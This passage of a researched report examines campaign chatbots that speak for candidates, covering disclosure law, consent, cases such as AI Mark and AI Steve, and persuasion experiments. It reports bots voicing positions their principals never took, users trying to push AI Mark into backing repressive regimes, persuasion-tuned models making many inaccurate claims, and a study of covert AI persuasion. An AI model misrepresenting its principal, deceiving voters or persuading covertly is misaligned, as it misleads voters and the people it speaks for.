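Political texting offers a model for a compromise. In 2018 the FCC decided that texting was not a common-carrier service, which left mobile companies free to set their own conditions. They allowed political texts, but they ask campaigns that send bulk texts from ordinary phone numbers to verify their identity through a nonprofit called Campaign Verify. A developer could accept the same kind of certificate as evidence that a chatbot's sponsor is a real campaign. The certificate would not show whether the bot's answers were true, but the developer would no longer have to investigate every obscure local race itself.

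### What the law asks of a disclosed, authorised bot

Existing law mostly allows a labelled chatbot that the candidate has approved. The table lists the last reported status of each rule and proposal as of early December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Effect on the bot |
|---|---|---|
| California's bot law | In force since July 2019 | A clear disclosure removes liability |
| North Dakota's House Bill 1167 | In force since August 2025 | Fixed label if it imitates a face or voice; text alone is exempt |
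| New Jersey's bot law | Approved January 2020 | Disclosure at the outset if it solicits support |
| New Jersey's A4729 | In an Assembly committee since May 2026 | Disclosure before it describes the candidate's positions |
| New Jersey's S3702 | Introduced February 2026 | Apparently barred in the last 90 days before an election |
| FCC ruling on AI voices | In force since February 2024 | Recipient's prior consent for voice calls to mobile phones |
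| S. 1213 | In a Senate committee | None unless it is materially deceptive |
| EU AI Act, duty to disclose | In force since August 2026 | People must be able to tell that it is an AI system |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Postponed to 2 December 2027 | Risk management, record-keeping and human oversight |

California's law forbids using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them and influence a vote. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, anyone who discloses the bot is not liable. The law was written with social media in mind. It defines a bot as an "automated online account", according to Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019). That definition may not cover a chat window on a campaign's own website. A bill to amend the law passed the Assembly in 2025, but a Senate committee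 held it that August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

In North Dakota, a candidate could face different duties depending on whether her bot speaks or only writes text. Under the Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1167* (2025), political content that uses AI to "visually or audibly impersonate a human" must carry a prominent statement that AI generated it, even if the candidate agreed to the impersonation. A bot that only writes text needs no such statement, however convincingly it writes as her. The required statement also need not say who is responsible for the bot.

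New Jersey Legislature's *P.L. 2019, Chapter 486* (2020) already requires a bot that solicits support for a candidate to identify itself at the outset, but it too defines a bot as an online account. A4729 would close that gap by covering websites and computer programs that simulate conversation. It would apply to any generative chatbot that tells voters about a candidate's accomplishments, positions or qualifications, whether or not it asks for their vote.

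According to the law firm O'Toole Scrivo's *Proposed New Jersey Legislation Signals Expanding AI Compliance Obligations* (2026), the label would have to be hard for later users to remove, where technically feasible. This would help keep the notice on clips that people share. The penalty would be $6,000 for a first offence and $12,000 for each later one. The bill also covers school-board elections, so a volunteer who forgot to label a friend's campaign bot could owe more than the campaign had spent.

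New Jersey legislators are also considering a bill much closer to South Korea's approach. S3702 would prohibit AI-generated communications meant to influence an election in the 90 days before it, according to LegiPlex's summary, *New Jersey Senate Bill S3702* (2026). Such a ban would probably face a constitutional challenge. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down on free-speech grounds a California law against materially deceptive election media, and a ban on non-deceptive chatbots would be harder to defend than a ban on deceptive ones.

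**Telephone calls.** The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice. In February 2024 the FCC ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as artificial. A campaign therefore needs the recipient's prior consent to call a mobile phone with such a voice, though it can make three such calls to a home landline in 30 days without consent. The candidate's permission to copy her voice does not change these rules. Civox planned to make 100,000 AI calls a day, and if most of them were to mobiles, it would have needed prior consent from a very large number of voters.

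The ruling doesn't apply when a voter phones the bot or types to it on a website, because the campaign has not placed a call. Its authority also became less secure in June 2025, when the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that trial judges need not follow the FCC's reading of the Act in civil lawsuits. A pending bill listed in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) would amend the Act itself to require disclosure of AI in robocalls.

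**Federal elections.** In September 2024 the Federal Election Commission declined to write new rules on AI in campaign adverts, saying that the existing law against fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology a campaign uses. That law bars candidates and their agents from falsely speaking for a rival in a damaging way, and bars anyone from posing as a candidate's campaign to raise money. An authorised bot does neither, and an unauthorised bot from admirers who never ask for donations would probably not break the law either, so an unwilling candidate gets little help from it. The commission's disclaimer rules require a political committee's public website to state who paid for it, which Anthropic's policy does not.

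S. 1213 would not restrict honest bots. According to the summary in PolicySoup's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025), it also covers only audio and visual media and judges them by the impression a reasonable person would get. Julie Johnson sponsors the House version, as Steptoe's August edition shows. Her bill would probably not have covered typed answers from Allred's puppy chatbot, even if they were false.

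The European Union's AI Act goes much further. It classes as high-risk any AI system meant to influence how people vote, except those whose output voters don't encounter directly, such as software for planning a campaign's logistics. A candidate chatbot is therefore high-risk even when the candidate has approved it and every voter has read the label. Whoever supplies the bot under their own name, usually the vendor or the campaign, will have to assess its risks, log its operation, test its accuracy, provide for human oversight and register it.

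These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed them to 2 December 2027. The simpler duty to let people know they are talking to an AI system already applies. A separate EU regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, probably covers many candidate bots too. It requires adverts to identify their sponsor and limits the use of personal data to target them online.

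The high-risk rules come closest to satisfying the public-law view, since elected legislators wrote them and they apply to every developer's models. They would also be expensive to follow. A large party could spread the cost over hundreds of candidates, but an independent like Anno would have to pay a vendor the full cost and might decide to do without a chatbot.

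## What the candidate's consent covers in practice

When OpenAI suspended the account behind Dean.Bot, one of its two complaints was that the bot impersonated Dean Phillips without his consent. This suggests that Phillips hadn't agreed to the bot, but his side never made clear whether he had. His campaign didn't answer an email from Spectrum News (2024), and We Deserve Better, the super PAC that had paid for the bot, wouldn't add to what it had told The Washington Post.

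Phillips may also have had a legal reason to keep quiet. *OpenAI Bans Custom GPT Dean.bot for Violating Political Generative AI Chatbot Rules* pointed out that the super PAC had to admit either that it had acted without his permission or that he might have broken campaign finance rules by working with it. Anyone who thinks consent makes a candidate chatbot acceptable therefore has to explain how a super PAC could lawfully get that consent.

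### When agreeing may break the law

US federal law limits what people may give to candidates, and super PACs may not give them anything. Money that a super PAC spends in cooperation or consultation with a candidate, or at the candidate's request, counts as a gift. We Deserve Better therefore could not legally have paid for a bot that Phillips had ordered.

The Federal Election Commission applies a three-part test to adverts and similar communications: who paid, what the communication contains, and how the payer and the candidate dealt with each other. The third part is met if the candidate asks for the advert, or if the payer proposes it and the candidate "assents to the suggestion". If Matt Krisiloff, the super PAC's co-founder, had phoned Phillips and offered to clone him, and Phillips had agreed, that agreement would have given OpenAI the consent it wanted and also met the third part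 of the test.

The bot might have been lawful even then, because the commission's test excludes most of what a group publishes on its own website. But coordinated spending on things other than communications can also count as a gift, and lawyers have fought in court over where the website exemption ends, so a cautious campaign would not want to rely on it for a chatbot.

A candidate has one fairly safe way to consent. The commission has explained that a request to the general public, such as a notice on an open web page, doesn't count as a request to the super PAC that reads it. Campaigns already use this rule to post hints publicly for friendly groups. A candidate could likewise announce that anyone may build a bot of her from her published speeches, as long as it carries a label. But if she then privately tested the super PAC's bot or corrected its instructions, that would again count as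 coordination. So she can safely give only general consent, which leaves her almost no control over the bot.

Unpaid volunteers have much more freedom. Federal rules generally let individuals campaign online in their own time, even in coordination with the candidate, without counting their work as a campaign contribution. Supporters who build a bot at home could therefore email the candidate to ask for her consent.

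A developer that required the candidate's written consent would in effect reserve candidate chatbots for official campaigns and volunteers. That may be sensible, since super PACs have plenty of other ways to spend money, but it would allow much less than Dean.Bot's makers had in mind.

OpenAI also did not act against every unauthorised imitation. At the time, its GPT Store, where users share customised versions of ChatGPT, offered several unofficial bots imitating Donald Trump and fewer imitating Joe Biden. OpenAI responded much more quickly to Dean.Bot, which had a funded political committee behind it, so the company may have been more concerned about the campaigning than about the missing consent.

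Requiring consent would also let candidates veto bots that their opponents build. In 2024 Don Beyer, a congressman from Virginia, refused to debate a challenger named Hensel, who made a stand-in for him called DonBot. It used OpenAI's models through the API and drew on Beyer's official websites, his press releases and federal election data. According to Gizmodo, Reuters tested DonBot and found most of its policy answers straightforward, but the bot said that Beyer had endorsed nobody for president when he had endorsed Kamala Harris.

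Beyer had good reason to object to a rival's chatbot speaking as him, particularly since the rival might gain from its mistakes. But voters also had an interest in a debate, and a strict consent rule would have let Beyer refuse one and block the substitute too. A bot that reported his positions without speaking as him would have served those voters nearly as well and wronged him less.

### Anno's avatar

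Consent is clearest when a candidate builds the bot himself. Takahiro Anno, an AI engineer, and his supporters made an avatar of him for the 2024 race for governor of Tokyo. It answered 8,600 questions based on his published platform, and voters could question it on YouTube or by telephone. He had clearly authorised it, and he had no outside vendor to blame for wrong answers. The avatar doesn't seem to have caused him serious embarrassment.

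Anno founded a party, Team Mirai, in May 2025 and won its only seat in the upper house of Japan's parliament that summer. The party now also holds 11 of the 465 seats in the lower house. It has used chatbots to collect opinions as well as to answer questions. Readers of its manifesto could discuss a passage with a chatbot, which turned their suggestions into proposed edits that the party accepted or rejected.

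Requiring a person to approve any change to the manifesto limits how far the chatbot can commit the party. The chatbot can still say something silly to one reader, but that doesn't change the manifesto. An avatar that answers as the candidate has no such approval step, because a voter hears the answer before anyone can reject it.

### AI Steve

Steve Endacott, a businessman from Sussex, went further than Anno when he stood for Parliament in Brighton Pavilion in July 2024 and put an AI avatar of himself on his leaflets. He told NBC News that he was the real politician but was "controlled by my co-pilot" (NBC New York, 2024).

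The co-pilot, AI Steve, ran on technology from Neural Voice, a company that Endacott chaired. It answered in speech and text from a database of his party's policies. If the database had no policy on a subject, AI Steve researched it online and then pressed the caller to suggest one. When news of AI Steve spread online, it received about 1,000 calls in one night. The callers' main concern was the safety of Palestinians, followed by bins, bicycle lanes, immigration and abortion.

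Endacott's consent therefore covered subjects on which he had no position yet. He tried to deal with this through volunteers he called validators, preferably locals with a long daily commute, who were to score proposed policies from 1 to 10 each week. A policy with more than 50% would pass. He told NBC that he wanted thousands of them, while Fox News' *UK parliamentary candidate runs as 'first AI lawmaker' with interactive AI avatar* (2024), which draws on Reuters, gives the number as 500. The validators would judge only the policies that came out of the conversations, so callers would still hear whatever the model generated.

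It was also unclear whom AI Steve meant by "I". When NBC asked about Brexit, it said that "it's my responsibility to implement and optimize this decision" regardless of its personal views. If it was speaking as Endacott, the promise and the views were his. But its maker also presented it as a politician in its own right, and in that case the promise came from a chatbot that has no views and could never hold the responsibility.

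The Electoral Commission, which oversees British elections, said that the elected candidate would be the MP, whatever AI application he chose to use. In Wyoming that summer, the county clerk gave much the same ruling on VIC, the chatbot that Victor Miller wanted to make mayor of Cheyenne. According to Fortune (2024), she said that VIC couldn't run because it wasn't a registered voter, and that listing it would confuse people. These rulings settle who takes the seat, but not whether that person has to honour what the software told people.

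Endacott never had to face that problem. AI Steve could reportedly hold up to 10,000 conversations at once, but Endacott finished last with 179 votes, or 0.3%, according to NDTV (2024). The campaign also served as a kind of advertisement, since AI Steve was one of seven characters Neural Voice created to show off its technology. Endacott denied that he was promoting his business and said he owned less than 10% of the platform.

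### AI Mark

Neural Voice's next politician was Mark Sewards, the Labour MP for Leeds South West and Morley, who launched an AI version of himself in August 2025. He wasn't running for election at the time, so AI Mark was not strictly a candidate chatbot, but it is the most useful of the three examples because Sewards has described in detail what it was like to be responsible for it.

Neural Voice, a company based in the Labour MP's constituency, built the bot for free. UK Parliament (2025) lists "the creation and hosting of an AI voice assistant" in its register of members' interests as a gift in kind worth £3,000. The Nightly notes that the company's chairman was Endacott, who had run for Parliament himself a year earlier. Nothing suggests that this affected the bot's answers. But a politician who authorises a bot is also trusting the vendor, and constituents can't see what instructions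 the vendor has given the model.

The bot used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. OpenAI doesn't seem to have objected, and it had less reason to object than it did with Dean.Bot, since Sewards had consented and answering questions about potholes isn't campaigning. Sewards spent about two hours recording his voice, answering questions chosen to bring out a range of emotions. Listening later, he thought he had sounded too posh and direct at times, and some people thought the bot seemed a bit angry when it couldn't answer.

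The written material for the AI version of MP Mark Sewards came from his speeches in Parliament, his social media and his earlier correspondence with constituents on policy, according to West Leeds Dispatch's *MP Mark Sewards launches AI version of himself*. He could consent to the use of his own replies, but if the material also included the constituents' letters, he couldn't consent for the people who wrote them.

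PoliticsHome spent an hour questioning AI Mark on launch day (*I Spoke To Britain's First AI MP And It Got A Bit*, 2025). The bot mostly repeated Labour's positions, and it refused to rank the parties or name a favourite former prime minister. But it also said that Tony Blair's decision to go to war in Iraq had damaged public trust in Labour and made the party more cautious abroad. Sewards himself had never spoken publicly about Iraq. He explained that the bot had drawn on his policy positions and other answers he had given it. The bot also wrote a Tinder profile for Sewards, who has a wife and children.

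Sewards then tightened the bot's limits and found that each new restriction made it less useful. In *What ‘AI Mark’ taught me about the realities of the new technology*, he describes people spending hours trying to break it, including one person from Ukraine who kept trying to get it to support various repressive regimes. After thousands of conversations, he restricted it to responding to key phrases, and he admits that by then it was hard to tell apart from an ordinary chatbot. Some constituents did get answers about potholes, streetlights and housing.

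The bot saved the politician no time, because he read every transcript in case a constituent's question had gone unanswered. He also answered for the bot's behaviour himself, to reporters and then in print. Most people probably hope that a politician who agrees to be imitated will do this, but very few would have time during an election.

| | Anno's avatar | AI Steve | AI Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
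| Builder | Anno and his supporters | Neural Voice, which Endacott chaired | Neural Voice, as a gift |
| What it answered from | His published platform | Party policies, then internet research | Speeches, social media, correspondence |
| Reported use | 8,600 questions | About 1,000 calls in one night | Thousands of conversations |
| Main trouble | None widely reported | Confusion over who the candidate was | Views he had never voiced; a dating profile |
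| Who answered for it | Anno | Endacott | Sewards, who read every transcript |

### Text bots in the 2026 midterms

All three of these men publicly put their names to their bots, but the American campaigns that used AI to text voters in 2026 mostly preferred not to. Javaid (2026) reports in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that vendors trained bots to sound like candidates and hold personal conversations with thousands of voters at once. The vendors told her that their clients weren't keen on publicity. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, one of the firms, said that some candidates wanted to protect their "secret sauce" and that nobody knew yet how the public would feel about the tool.

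Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist who trains campaigns to use AI, says a person almost always writes and sends the first text, and the software takes over when the voter replies. Vector Political had sent 2.5 million texts by July and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, some lasting hours. Convos worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and had reached about half of its target of more than 100 for 2026. A third firm, Akillion, lets customers run their own bots, and its chief executive, Aaron Sheeks, said many of his clients were running for office.

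The vendors don't consistently describe who is speaking. Sheeks offers campaigns "a trained AI employee", and Tom Carroll of Convos calls his product the greatest volunteer a campaign has ever had. A campaign can blame a mistake on an employee or a volunteer more easily than on a bot that texts as the candidate. Deseret News reports that Convos builds its bots entirely from the candidate's website, past remarks and favourite talking points. The same material could support a bot that speaks as the candidate or one that speaks as an employee or volunteer. One line in the prompt may decide which, and a candidate who has approved "AI texting" may never have seen it.

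Campaigns largely decided what voters learned about the AI. Convos encourages its clients to say in the first text that an AI agent is behind it, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, but doesn't require them to. Andrew Missey, the company's co-founder, said that some people ask more and talk for longer when they know they're texting with an AI. This is an anecdote from someone selling the product, but if it holds up, campaigns have little to gain by hiding the AI. Convos also stops texting people who ask it to, even if they ask in their own words.

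Javaid reports that campaigns in North Dakota and California must disclose in their first message that they are using a virtual assistant. This requirement seems broader than the two states' labelling laws, which may not cover a bot that only writes texts.

A candidate's consent may make a chatbot's texts legitimate, but even when the texts are honestly labeled, voters have no easy way to check that the candidate consented. Visitors to an official website don't have this problem. A text from an unfamiliar number looks the same whether the candidate approved the bot or has never heard of it. Stefanie Party, a voter in Cleveland who was getting up to five political texts a day, told Javaid that she had no idea who was on the other side.

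Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia against the Republican incumbent, Riley Moore, was at least open about his decision to use chatbots to text voters. He described himself as "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to block new data centres that lacked local support. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), he said that using the chatbots was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign. He went ahead because he wanted people to "feel seen and listened to".

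Parsi's reason doesn't quite fit the technology. If a voter spends twenty minutes telling a bot about a closed mine, Parsi has listened only if somebody passes the story on to him. He might get a weekly summary or read some conversations himself, and either would tell him more than most candidates learn from an unanswered leaflet. But a candidate who authorises a bot to listen on her behalf also takes on the job of finding out what voters told it, and a campaign can easily give the permission without doing that job.

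### Why other vendors refuse

Some companies that sell political texting won't let AI write the replies. Josh Justice, who runs Peerly, accepts AI for analysing data or guiding volunteers, but he told Javaid that he doesn't think it is ethical to use generative AI to communicate with voters. He said a disclaimer would make it "a lot better" but would defeat the purpose of what everybody had set out to do. He presumably meant that campaigns adopted this kind of texting so that volunteers could talk to voters. On that view the candidate's permission hardly matters, because the voter still isn't talking to a person.

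Nathan Rifkin, co-head of Scale to Win, which works for progressive groups, objects on more practical grounds. He warns that a bot can give false information and that users can lead it into saying "some pretty horrific things", which is worse in the candidate's voice. People spent hours trying to break AI Mark, which suggests that Rifkin is right to expect attempts. Sewards was a single backbencher in a quiet August, whereas a Senate candidate's bot in October would attract opponents with a budget, ready to post screenshots of its mistakes.

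Both men sell a service that competes with the bots, so they would lose business if campaigns stopped needing volunteers to type. But they could have added AI replies to their own products and charged for them. They haven't, which makes their objections somewhat more credible.

### Answers that nobody foresaw

The Iraq answer helps show what a politician agrees to when he authorises a bot. Sewards had approved the bot's sources, voice and limits, but he had never said anything about Iraq, so he had not approved any sentence about it.

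His consent might cover only answers he had seen in advance. Nearly everything AI Mark said, including the Iraq answer, would then be unauthorised, and candidates could consent only to bots that play prepared clips. His consent might instead cover everything the bot could say, including the Tinder profile. Voters could then hold him responsible for all of it, but it's hard to believe he meant to agree to that much.

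On the most plausible reading, which lies in between, he agreed to answers that follow from positions he has taken. That permission covers a bot saying that Sewards supports his party's published rail policy, but not one inferring his views on a war from his other views. The model produces quotations and guesses in the same confident tone, so the voter can't tell which one she is hearing.

This problem grows with the number of conversations. If one in a thousand of Vector Political's 20,000 to 30,000 conversations contained a position the candidate never took, there would be 20 to 30 such conversations across its clients. Sewards dealt with this by reading everything, but few campaigns could read that many conversations. Software could flag doubtful answers, but someone would still have to decide whether the candidate agreed with them, and on some questions only the candidate would know.

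California has addressed a similar problem for performers. Since 2025, it has refused to enforce certain contract terms that let a company replace a performer's work with a digital copy, if the contract doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union. The law wasn't written for campaigns, but a developer or vendor could also ask for permission that describes specific uses. A candidate's permission might list the documents the bot may draw on, say whether it speaks as her or as an assistant, and require it to take a message when those documents don't answer the question, as AI Mark did. The bot would answer fewer of voters' questions, but more of its answers would be the candidate's own.

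### Taking permission back

A candidate's bot needs updating when the candidate changes position. DonBot's mistake about Beyer's endorsement shows how easily an imitation can be out of date or miss something, even with plenty of official sources. An authorised bot should do better because the campaign can add a new document the same day, but old speeches stay in the bot's document store unless somebody removes them. After a candidate reverses her position on a tax, her bot could defend either the old position or the new one, depending on which passage it retrieves.

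Switching off a chatbot is more urgent when its candidate leaves the race. Phillips ended his campaign on 6 March 2024 and endorsed Biden. Had an authorised Dean.Bot still been running, it would have kept generating appeals to vote against Biden until somebody switched it off. Consent that expires on polling day, or on withdrawal if that comes first, would deal with most such cases.

A candidate who consents to a chatbot usually can't turn it off herself. OpenAI and Delphi made the decisions that took Dean.Bot offline, and Phillips doesn't appear to have played any part. Sewards could get his bot changed because he was working directly with its maker. A candidate whose campaign has hired a texting firm would have to go through her staff and then the firm, which is slow if the bot is saying something damaging the weekend before the election. If a super PAC runs the bot, she can disown it publicly,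 but she should be careful about privately asking for changes, because discussing the content may count as coordination.

After the bot is switched off, the vendor may still hold two hours of recordings of the candidate's voice, more than enough for a new clone, and transcripts of what voters told the bot. A careful contract would require the vendor to delete the recordings and return or destroy the transcripts, but it could do nothing about clips that users had already posted.

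### Who has to keep the promise

Suppose a bot texts a voter, "I will keep the Elm Street library open," and the candidate wins and votes to close it. A business might have to pay if its chatbot misled a customer in a similar way. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

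Voters can't normally sue over a broken campaign promise, however, whether a person or a machine made it. In 2008 the High Court in London refused to make the British government hold a referendum that a campaigner said Labour had promised in its manifesto, and it regarded such promises as a matter for politics. The library voter is therefore no worse off legally than if the candidate had made the promise on her doorstep. The voter's loss is political, because a candidate who breaks her own promise has to explain why she changed her mind, but if her chatbot made the promise, she can say, perhaps truthfully, that it was a mistake.

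A candidate could rule out that excuse by stating in advance that she will stand by her bot's answers unless she publicly corrects them within, say, a week. Few candidates would sign such a statement for a bot that composes its own replies, and voters could use that reluctance to help judge how far to trust the bot. Endacott came closest when he promised that his decision would always be his voters' decision, but that promise would have bound him to the validators' scores, not to anything AI Steve had said on the phone.

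If a super PAC's bot promises that a candidate will keep the library open, the committee can't keep that promise because it will never hold office, and the candidate can truthfully say that she never authorised the bot. If she had publicly given anyone permission to imitate her, she would have lent her name to promises she had no chance to check.

Unlike a phone call or a website conversation, a text stays on the voter's phone, which Justice gave as a reason campaigns like texting. That also helps the voter, who would have a dated copy of the library promise to show a reporter.

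## Whether candidate chatbots would change votes

OpenAI first justified its campaign ban partly by saying that it didn't yet know how well its tools could persuade people. Researchers have since found, in experiments on tens of thousands of participants, that a chatbot arguing openly for a position usually shifts the views of people who talk to it, and that part of the effect lasts for weeks. They know much less about how many voters would talk to one during a campaign, but the early figures are low.

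In the main experiments, the bots argued for a candidate or a policy, but none spoke as the candidate, so any claim about the effect of imitation is a guess. A voter might give more weight to "I will oppose the bypass" than to the same promise in the third person, or she might give it less weight because she expects candidates to praise themselves.

### Dialogues with voters in three countries

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiments closest to a real candidate chatbot. They covered the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. For the three national elections, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to talk with a model that supported one of the leading candidates. The conversations lasted only three to five rounds.

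More than 2,000 Americans took part in the US experiment, for about six minutes each. The bot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*) on a 100-point scale (Petrova, 2025, *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*). In experiments with about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland (Scientific American, *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*), the bots shifted ratings of the candidates by about ten points on average (Smithsonian Magazine). Roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

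The American effect may have been smaller because voters had already heard so much about Donald Trump. If so, a bot for an unknown state senate candidate could have a larger effect than one for a presidential nominee.

However, a higher rating for a candidate does not necessarily change a vote. A Trump supporter whose rating of Harris rises from 10 to 14 out of 100 will still vote for Trump. Participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects would carry over to real politics (Nature Asia, 2025).

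### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues. More than 42,000 people took part, all in the UK, according to *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026). Participants rated their agreement with a statement, discussed it with a model for nine minutes on average, and rated their agreement again. The average shift was 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would produce a shift of 15.9 points.

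GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. By this measure, OpenAI's ban on campaign chatbots covers a more persuasive tool than its ban on campaign emails. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Personalisation made the models only 0.43 points more persuasive on average. The researchers gave models the participants' starting views and reasons, and trained some on their demographic details too. These results give little support to OpenAI's rule against personalised messages as a way to limit persuasive power, though there may be good privacy reasons for it.

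The models were most persuasive when they supplied a lot of facts. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The researchers also trained a second model to choose the most promising of at least a dozen possible replies. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

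### The cost in accuracy

The same instructions made the models less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue from information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive conditions, the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of them were inaccurate.

The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one large model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. So an honest campaign may lose few votes if a developer requires truthfulness. But a vendor who adjusts a bot only to make it more persuasive could also make its answers less accurate, and so break a rule against deception without intending to deceive anyone.

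Voters are unlikely to catch these errors. In later experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*) asked participants whether their conversation partner had "lied or made things up". The answers had almost no correlation (*r* = 0.05) with the share of claims that were actually false, so a developer that relied on complaints from voters would miss most of the errors.

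A rule about accuracy could also affect parties unequally. Scientific American reports that in Lin's experiments, bots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims. In a commentary that Nature Asia quotes, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn of "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". A developer that applied the same accuracy standard to every bot might then shut down more conservative bots than liberal ones. This strengthens the case for banning all candidate chatbots, which would treat the parties equally.

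### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also compared AI with people skilled at persuasion. Participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text, typically for 14 minutes, without being told whether their partner was a person or a machine. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and canvassers from a fundraising firm. The researchers offered prizes of up to £1,000 to the best performers in these groups.

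| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's lead seems to come from speed and volume. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

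This matters for text campaigns because Convos has its bots say a sentence, introduce themselves and ask a question. A bot that texts that briefly may persuade about as well as a very good human, which is still better than most volunteers. A bot on a website can give longer answers, so it could keep more of the advantage.

The researchers also tested whether AI could change what people do. They gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers. But donating part of a £1 bonus is very different from changing a vote. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on political behaviour, but Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite it as evidence that a bot's effect on attitudes can be unrelated to its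 effect on behaviour.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A campaign would therefore gain most by using its bot in the last few weeks before the vote. That gives some support to rules like South Korea's and Brazil's, which tighten as the vote approaches, although neither country wrote its rule to limit persuasion itself.

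### Hidden argument, open argument and labels

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, followed 3,160 people who used a chatbot over eight weeks. They randomly assigned some participants to a bot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and a third group did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

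The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The covert bot may have had few chances to argue, since most people don't often bring up economic policy with a chatbot, so secrecy probably wasn't the main reason for the difference.

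A candidate chatbot is much more like the open conversation than the covert argument, since anyone who visits its website or answers its text knows the subject is politics. So the result for covert argument gives little reassurance about the voters who do talk to one. But Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot can't force people into such a conversation, and they conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy.

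Telling people that they are talking to a machine doesn't seem to make it less persuasive. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Chen, Kalla and colleagues had a bot argue that undocumented immigrants should qualify for lower in-state college tuition. The bot told some participants it was an AI and others it was a human. Both versions were equally persuasive, immediately and five weeks later.

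A notice about the bot's purpose appears to have more effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent makes it less persuasive. Before the chat, one group in the experiment saw a card that stated the intent and showed the bot's instructions word for word. Campaigns could easily do the same. Dean.Bot's notice called the bot a fun educational tool, although its makers were trying to win votes for Phillips. Anyone who thinks disclosure can make candidate chatbots acceptable has good reason to ask for a notice that says "this bot is trying to win your vote".

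### Why a campaign would see smaller effects

Participants in most of these experiments were paid to have a conversation, but campaigns have to find people who will talk without pay. Chen, Kalla and colleagues tested how hard that is by advertising a chatbot on Meta's platforms. Even when they offered people a dollar to chat, only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advert wrote at least two messages to the bot. They also noticed that the participants they had recruited for their experiments through Prolific, a survey platform, engaged more willingly than people who came through the adverts.

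The voters who do reply may not be the ones a campaign needs. Supporters may write back to offer encouragement, and committed opponents may write back to argue. In the 2025 experiments, the average effect was 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the bot, compared with 9.4 overall, so a bot that mostly attracts supporters will change fewer minds, though it might encourage those supporters to turn out.

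A chatbot could have less effect in a close race than in an experiment, partly because opponents can respond. Participants in a typical experiment hear from one chatbot and answer questions straight away, whereas voters also see adverts, news and perhaps the rival's own chatbot.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence yet of AI persuasion working outside studies. That is a fair reason to doubt the most alarming forecasts, but weaker evidence that the bots don't work. Campaigns have only recently begun to use them widely, many of the vendors' clients want to keep their use quiet, and an effect of a few hundred votes would be nearly impossible to detect in an election result. Simon offers a more specific explanation for the lack of evidence. He thinks the difficulty is in getting people's attention rather than in persuading them.

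### Votes from 100,000 texts

The reply rates that vendors report allow a rough estimate of how many votes a bot could move. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that about 5 to 10% of people respond to Vector Political's texts, and 10 to 20% of those exchange ten or more messages.

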